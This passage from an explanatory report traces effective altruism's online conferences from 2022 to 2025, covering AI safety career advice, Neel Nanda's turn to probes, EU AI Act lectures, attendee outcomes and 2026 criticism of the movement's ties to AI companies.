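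Nanda's goal had also changed by July 2025, when he was running DeepMind's interpretability team. Wiblin, who interviewed him that month, wrote that Nanda no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely. Nanda now aimed to identify most of the concepts a model is using, most of the time, and to cover the gaps with other safety methods.

In the interview, published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes". A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect one concept, such as an intention to deceive. It can show that the concept is present without explaining the algorithm that uses it. In London he had called an early attempt to use probes to find out what a model believes "very, very initial and janky".

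This weakens the 2023 talk's most ambitious reason for entering the field. Probes can make a developer more confident that a model is honest, but Nanda now wanted several methods because he didn't expect any one of them to settle the question. The case for learning the skills is less affected, since using probes also requires working with a network's internal activity.

### Advice on careers

Nanda advised newcomers to start quickly. He warned against spending two months or more reading papers first, and told them to write code, experiment with models and find collaborators who would point out when an attractive hypothesis was wrong. He thought they could learn whether they enjoyed the work in about 20 hours. The application task for his places on SERI MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, required 10 to 20 hours of research, and about 70 people had completed it.

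He also thought that effective altruists worried too much about finding the single most important research question, and told them to pick a problem that seemed fun. Nanda had turned down some very good applicants, so a listener in 2023 could not count on finding a supervised place to work on his field's many unsolved problems. He noticed that people in the movement favoured his field over other kinds of alignment research, but he still wanted more people in it, along with ten times as many in every other area.

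Attendees could ask for advice on their career plans at the careers fair, at office hours or by contacting one of the 2023 ambassadors, who came from different cause areas. The organisers also asked other experienced attendees to answer requests from first-timers. None of the three people who commented in the 2023 discussion thread mentioned talking to an ambassador, so the scheme's results are unknown.

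The 2022 attendees left a better record of the advice they received:

- Shreyans Chordia learned that volunteering on small projects at several organisations is a way to test one's fit and find out what the organisations need, and planned to try it at one.
- Ander Morgan, who wanted to work in operations (the running of an organisation), heard from people in such jobs that applicants should show public evidence of their involvement, for example by posting on the movement's forum.
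- Morgan's contacts also recommended a database of candidates for operations jobs. A few days after signing up, Morgan received an invitation to a closed recruitment round.
- Several people further into their careers told Tristan Williams that their first job had often been unrelated to their later work, and that young members of the movement put too much pressure on themselves to get it right.

Most of this applies to AI safety as well as other causes. People can do a small project quickly and learn more about their fit from it than from further reflection. The advice about first jobs depends more on the cause. Someone who expects human-level AI in 30 years has time for an unrelated first job, but someone who expects it in five may not. Bergal had discussed this disagreement about timelines in 2020.

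Williams got the most out of one-on-one meetings and the office hours after talks, and recommended prioritizing them over the talks. At one office hours session, an attendee admitted feeling constant pressure to work more to help more people. Others replied that it is important to work at a pace one can keep up for years, and that choosing the right cause matters more than working a few extra hours.

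### What the discussion threads can show

Berezhnoi opened a thread during each conference asking people to post if they had learned something useful, changed their plans or had a good meeting. Ten people who took part in 2022 replied, including seven ordinary attendees, a speaker, an organiser and a member of CEA's staff. The table counts their concrete next steps, plus one that the staff member heard about from a colleague.

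| Cause | Steps already taken | Steps planned or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Founding charities | Two applications to Charity Entrepreneurship, which trains founders | None |
| AI safety | One application to BlueDot Impact, which runs courses | A university AI safety hub (second-hand) |
| Farm animals | One possible collaboration found | Career reading and conversations |
| Climate | None | 10–20% of one person's annual donations |
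| Mental health | None | One trial call with a coach; one possible career as a therapist |
| Operations, for any cause | One database sign-up | None |

Neither AI safety entry clearly shows a new person entering the field. Chordia applied to BlueDot Impact but didn't say which course the application was for. BlueDot is best known for its AI safety courses but has also taught other subjects, and the rest of Chordia's career plans concerned farm animals. The second entry is about someone who was already organising a community around AI safety, though the help they received sounds useful. CEA's staff member reported that, during a meeting, a colleague helped this person look up professors who might support a hub at their university and think of ways to interest computer science PhD students.

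The charity applications have a clearer link to the conference. Christopher Strahle applied the night after hearing Steve Thompson's talk on starting a nonprofit, which came with an application form. Thompson had argued that people can rarely tell whether they would make good founders until they try, and that applying is quite a good way to find out. Alex_Z, who had admired the comment about aligning AI and people, also applied, met Thompson privately and credited his talk with changing their thinking about their career.

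The 2023 thread has three comments, and none of the commenters reported a concrete next step. Joseph Lemien learned a lot about food systems in Southeast Asia from someone at an animal charity. Nobody mentioned Nanda's talk or AI safety.

These comments don't show what share of attendees took any of these steps. About 900 people attended in 2022, and the seven ordinary attendees who commented are less than 1% of them. The one BlueDot application among the seven would imply about 130 across the conference if they were typical, but it may have been the only one. The comments were also replies to a request for good news, which people were more likely to answer if they had some. Five of the seven wrote by the day after the conference ended, too early to know whether an application had succeeded.

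The three commenters in 2023 didn't mention AI safety, which is no more informative. Even if they had been a random sample of the 1,300 attendees, there would be a 5% chance that none of them had taken a step towards AI safety when 63% of all attendees had.

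## 2024 to 2026: regulation lectures, a public livestream and the move to EA Connect

Few people commented in the 2023 thread, but that year's meetups better show what attendees cared about. *Updates for EAGxVirtual 2024* (2024) lists AI safety among the most popular 2023 meetups, along with global health, farmed animal welfare, mental health and one for mid- to late-career professionals. The organisers planned at least 100 sessions for November 2024, a record, and expected people from 86 countries. Twenty-seven registrants were the only ones from their country.

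As a trial, the organisers also streamed more than 30 hours of talks publicly. Registration was free, but the organisers wrote in *EAGxVirtual 2024* that attendees had still been emailing to ask whether they should come. Some could not commit to a whole weekend. Others felt unqualified, did not want to take somebody's place, were unsure how old or experienced the other attendees would be, or had found earlier online events disappointing. The organisers assumed that more people had the same doubts but never wrote. One of them added that most people watch talks live or not at all, despite the common advice to catch up on the recordings later.

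People who watched only the stream missed the meetups, office hours, career workshops and one-on-one meetings. If they wanted advice on their own situation, they had to ask for it in a public comment.

The organisers were unsure how much priority to give private meetings. In-person EA Global conferences emphasise them, but many EAGxVirtual attendees were newcomers, so the 2024 team put more effort into sessions to introduce ideas and connect people in the same region. This seems reasonable for people who don't yet know what to ask or whom to ask, but it is less suited to people who have chosen a field and need an introduction to an employer.

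### The lectures on general-purpose AI

On the Saturday evening, three experts gave lectures in memory of Sebastian Lodemann, who died in an accident in November 2023. He had worked on AI governance, pandemic prevention and career advising, according to *The passing of Sebastian Lodemann* (2023). Shortly before his death, he was explaining to German policymakers why the European Union's planned AI Act should cover general-purpose AI (systems such as language models that people can use for many tasks).

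*Sebastian Lodemann Memorial Lectures on Regulating General Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS)* (2024) lists an overview of the regulations by Claire Boine, a talk on the EU's code of practice by Céline Castets-Renard, and one by Richard Mallah on "a missing element" in the regulation, which the listing does not identify. The three speakers shared one hour.

A year earlier, Boine and Rolnick (2023) had objected in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that the draft law depended on a system's "intended purpose", an idea borrowed from product safety law. Under the European Commission's 2021 proposal, a system's purpose helped determine whether it counted as high-risk, and therefore which safety requirements applied. This works for a program that marks exams, because education is on the high-risk list. But a language model can mark exams, draft emails and write computer code, and if its developer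 declares no purpose, regulators can't use purpose to classify it.

Boine and Rolnick thought the problem came from the examples policymakers had in mind. In the late 2010s the best-known scandals involved COMPAS, a program that predicted whether defendants in the US would reoffend, and Cambridge Analytica, which used Facebook data to target voters. Both involved statistical tools with a specific use. In 2018 the Commission had defined AI as systems that act with some autonomy to achieve goals, but its 2021 proposal defined it as a kind of software. GPT-3, a language model with no intended purpose, had come out ten months before that proposal. Legislators added rules for such models only after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by then the rest of the text was written as if every system had a specific use.

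The final law partly answers this objection. CFG's *EU AI Act* explains that the EU decided to regulate general-purpose AI at the level of the underlying model, so the rules no longer depend on a declared use. Every provider must meet transparency requirements, and providers of riskier models that use more computing power must also act to prevent harm to health, safety, security, human rights and society. However, somebody still has to find out what a model can do. Boine and Rolnick listed unpredictable behaviour and reliance on companies' own reports among the weaknesses of the European Parliament's 2023 draft, and regulating the model instead of its use removes neither.

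The code of practice is guidance on how developers can comply with the Act. Castets-Renard, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, was helping to write it. Sharing4Good's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names her as a vice-chair for copyright. The Act had entered into force on 1 August 2024, three and a half months before the lectures, and its rules for general-purpose AI began to apply in August 2025. In July 2025 the Commission's AI Office was building its ability to enforce them. Sioli, in *EU Policy for General Purpose AI under the AI Act*, described a tender for AI safety work and a network of evaluators. Both need people who can test models, so the law has created technical as well as legal work for people who want to enter AI governance.

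### Southeast Asia and the career sessions

On the Friday, Li-Lian Ang spoke about openings for Southeast Asians. Ang worked at BlueDot Impact, the course provider that one 2022 attendee had applied to. The talk began at 13:00 UTC (20:00 in Jakarta and 21:00 in Manila), and at that hour it was much easier for people in the region to attend than the careers fair later that day. According to *Opportunities for Southeast Asians in AI safety and biosecurity* (2024), Ang planned to present projects by people in BlueDot's community, particularly those from the region, and explain how listeners could follow them.

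Examples like these are useful to someone who has never met anyone in the field because they show that a route exists, but they don't show how many people tried it and failed. The region's institutions also limit what a newcomer can do there. Kraprayoon (2025) wrote in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* that the major discussions of AI governance continue to exclude Southeast Asian countries, and recommended building up local research. Until that happens, some people who finish a course may have to work remotely or move abroad.

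*On-ramps* (2024), a more general careers talk, addressed the shortage of places. It proposed judging a career path by how much good each person does in it and how many new people it can absorb each year. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person on one path achieves 10 units of good but only 5 people can enter each year, while each person on another achieves 2 units and 100 can enter. The first path adds 50 units a year and the second adds 200. A movement that looked only at individual achievement would send everyone to the first path, and most of them would be turned away.

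The charity Ambitious Impact had already given this talk at EA Global: London 2024. *Building backwards*, the transcript from London, argues for "on-ramps", programmes that help promising people across the last gap before a job. It covers paths into policy, research and founding companies or charities. The argument applies well to AI safety research, where Neel Nanda had been rejecting very good applicants. If supervised places are the bottleneck, a conference that persuades another hundred people to apply will mostly lead to more rejections, although employers will have a somewhat better choice of applicants. More supervisors, or programmes that prepare people to work without close supervision, would help more.

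Other sessions were about choosing a direction. Sarah Pomeranz of Consultants for Impact spoke on developing a personal theory of change, an account of how one's work is supposed to lead to the results one wants. Other talks covered careers in biosecurity and in helping animals in poorer countries. Registered attendees could join workshops on finding a suitable role, less obvious careers and changing careers. The workshop on changing careers had the same title as Successif's *Career Transition Strategies*, which is for people with at least five years' experience who want to move into AI safety, but Successif may not have run the conference session.

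### The engineer who was asked for job-hunting help

One attendee at the 2024 conference, a software engineer, received several requests for one-on-one meetings about careers. The people who asked mostly wanted to know how to get hired, rather than which career would best fit the movement's priorities, which is the question 80,000 Hours specialises in. The engineer had not looked for a job in more than eight years, didn't feel able to help, and could not find anywhere better to send them. In a comment on *EAGxVirtual 2024*, the engineer asked whether a group for software engineers still existed and, if not, whether somebody would start one.

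According to the replies, the old group was no longer active, but its recordings and slides were still online and its chat server still existed. A data science group sometimes held events. A former organiser of a related group said that several small communities for technology workers had merged, one after another, into a single channel on EA Anywhere's Slack. The organiser did not know why the combined community had faded, but suspected a lack of leadership. They also thought that other communities already served software engineers well, including AI safety, where many engineers have the right skills, and groups for people who donate part of their income, since many engineering jobs pay well.

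That last suggestion covers what an engineer could do for the world, but the people who had booked the meetings were asking how to get a job. An engineer who is already convinced that AI safety matters may still not know which organisations are hiring, what their tests involve or how to describe ten years of ordinary commercial work to them. An AI safety group may be able to help, because its members have been through the process. It is much less useful to an engineer who cares about another cause, or who needs any job at all before thinking about causes.

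Conversely, a person who interviews well may get a job with "safety" in its title without asking whether the work reduces any risk. Advice about causes and advice about hiring need different advisers. A philosopher or researcher can discuss which problems matter most without having applied for a job recently. But hiring advice goes out of date quickly, so the best person to give it may be someone who found a job last month. Conference mentoring schemes usually look for experienced people, who have often gone the longest without looking for a job.

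Some organisations teach job-hunting. Probably Good's *How to (actually) get a job that makes a difference* is a workshop on finding openings, writing applications and building professional relationships. It is for people who already have some idea of the role they want, especially in AI safety. The engineer could have referred at least some of the people who asked to this workshop.

### EA Connect

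When CEA announced EA Connect for 5–7 December 2025, a reader asked whether it was EAGxVirtual under a new name. CEA replied that the format would be very similar, but that it wanted to establish EA Connect as a separate series. CEA recommended mentors' profiles to newcomers, and mentors could decline any request. Being able to decline probably made mentors easier to recruit, but it meant newcomers weren't guaranteed a meeting, and CEA had also warned of a shortage of mentors.

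The most detailed attendee account comes from Ondřej Kubů, a postdoctoral researcher in mathematical physics in Madrid who was looking for a job at the time. Kubů considers AI the most serious risk but was not ready to change careers and instead donates to AI governance and advocacy.

Two of the talks he described were about AI's long-term effects. Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the movement, argued that people must take some steps before AI begins to advance very rapidly, especially to prevent bad values from becoming permanent and to stop a small group from gaining too much power. Jeff Sebo discussed which beings deserve moral consideration. He said researchers largely agreed that existing AI systems were not conscious, but that within 5 to 10 years some systems might be close enough to consciousness to justify precautions.

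Joseph Savoie's talk on donations raised a harder question for Kubů. One slide listed what $1 million could buy in different causes: 200 lives saved with malaria nets, or help for 3 million farmed animals. For AI and other extreme risks, it listed only "fund 3-4 research projects". That works out to $5,000 per life saved with nets and roughly $250,000 to $330,000 per research project, with no estimate of what a project achieves.

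At office hours Kubů asked how a donor could evaluate AI governance work. Savoie replied that he gave little to it because it was so hard to evaluate. In an invented example, a $300,000 project might have a 1% to 10% chance of changing a law in a way that would lower the chance of a catastrophe by 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points. The best case would be 1,000 times as cost-effective as the worst, and a donor could read the project's entire output without learning which was closer to the truth.

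The slide may have exaggerated the contrast. Kubů reports that its climate figure was 6.1 gigatons of carbon dioxide. That is the World Bank's estimate of what reforming the whole food system could save, so no donor could achieve it with $1 million. A project can also be effective even if its results are hard to measure. Kubů continued to support AI governance but considered moving part of the money to pandemic preparedness, where results are easier to judge.

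Speakers at several sessions advised job seekers to have a public profile that employers can understand, meet people, work on their interpersonal skills, and find important work without waiting for instructions. Kubů found this advice clear but harder to follow for people with other strengths, and he was not sure how much of it applied outside the movement's own organisations. He also pledged during the event to give away 10% of his income, which is a definite result, but he had followed the movement since about 2020 and already donated to AI governance.

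### What attendees got from online events

CEA had a financial reason to keep holding online conferences. In February and March 2023, the head of its Community Events Programme surveyed about 500 people who had attended events in the second half of 2022. The survey covered five EAGx conferences, including EAGxVirtual 2022, and seven retreats, which are much smaller. The events had taken place three to eight months earlier, so respondents could report some results instead of predicting them.

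They described in their own words what they had gained, and the programme's head gave each outcome a number of points:

- 50 for starting a project in one of the movement's causes
- 20 for a job, internship or full-time grant at one of its organisations
- 10 for shifting one's focus to one of its causes
- 5 for meeting a future collaborator
- 1 for meeting someone who inspired the attendee to take an opportunity or cause more seriously

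He then reduced the points according to how likely the attendee thought the outcome would have been without the event. If someone found an internship but thought they had an even chance of finding it anyway, the 20 points would become 10. When comparing conferences with retreats, he also adjusted for the chance that an event would have gone ahead without CEA's support, based on a survey of the organisers.

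| Average per attendee | EAGxVirtual 2022 | In-person EAGx conferences |
|---|---|---|
| New connections | 3.7 | 7.8 |
| Connections that might lead to something important | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| Points for outcomes | 0.4 | 1.1 |

An average of 0.4 points is equivalent to one job for every 50 attendees, or one change of focus for every 25. The online conference cost $50 to $80 per person, about a tenth as much as the in-person ones, so for the same money it produced nearly five times as many connections and three to four times as many points. In the main comparison, EAGx conferences were 1.4 to 2.1 times as cost-effective as retreats, depending on the measure. The programme's head was about 75% confident that they were more cost-effective at all.

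He urged caution about all of this. Often only a minority of participants responded, their answers were short, and important results may take years to appear. One person awarded all the points, using a scale he had not designed rigorously, and he thought he might score the same answers differently a second time. The three best stories from each event earned between 20% and 55% of its points, so one more job or one fewer could noticeably change an event's average.

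The points don't distinguish between causes, so a job at an animal charity counts the same as one in AI safety. Some of the published stories concern AI. One attendee said the Singapore conference led to funding for independent alignment research and gave them the courage to apply to SERI MATS, the programme in which Nanda supervised researchers. They were accepted. By this account, the conference clearly moved someone further into the field, but it was held in person.

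EA Global: London 2025 had an average recommendation score of 9.07 out of 10, the highest CEA had recorded for an EA Global, according to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025). About a third of attendees responded (523 of 1,596). EAGxVirtual 2020 scored 0.63 lower, but it was within 0.07 of London's 2019 score, so most of the gap comes from the rise in London's score over six years. EA Global's stricter admissions may explain some of the rest.

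### Criticism in 2026 and what it means for recruits

In 2026 effective altruism's links to AI companies became a political issue. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that many of the movement's followers had gone to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, often on safety. Officials in the Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation, attacked the movement by name. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) also criticized the movement, but for being too close to the companies and too open to handing the future to AI.

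For someone choosing a first job in AI safety, Williams's criticism matters more. Safety staff inside a company can study its newest models and object before a release. They also depend on the company for their salary, and their presence may make it look safer than it is. At the online conferences, newcomers could hear from people working inside and outside AI companies. Qin and Nanda worked at DeepMind, while the AI speakers of 2024 included two legal scholars and a BlueDot staff member.

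Zachary Robinson, who runs CEA, replied to the critics in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He accepted that AI safety currently gets the most emphasis but called it false "to say EA is AI safety", since global health has received much more money for many years. This answers people who think the movement has only one cause, but doesn't address whether the people it recruits should work for AI companies. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at EA Global in New York, came closer to a defence when he said that nobody would take AI risk very seriously today without the movement's early work on it.

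The political attacks may also affect some of the career advice. Ander Morgan's contacts in 2022 recommended visible involvement in the movement, and speakers at EA Connect recommended a public profile. Following this advice probably still helps with employers inside the movement, but applicants for US government policy jobs now have a reason to be cautious about it, because senior officials there have called the movement's ideas dangerous.
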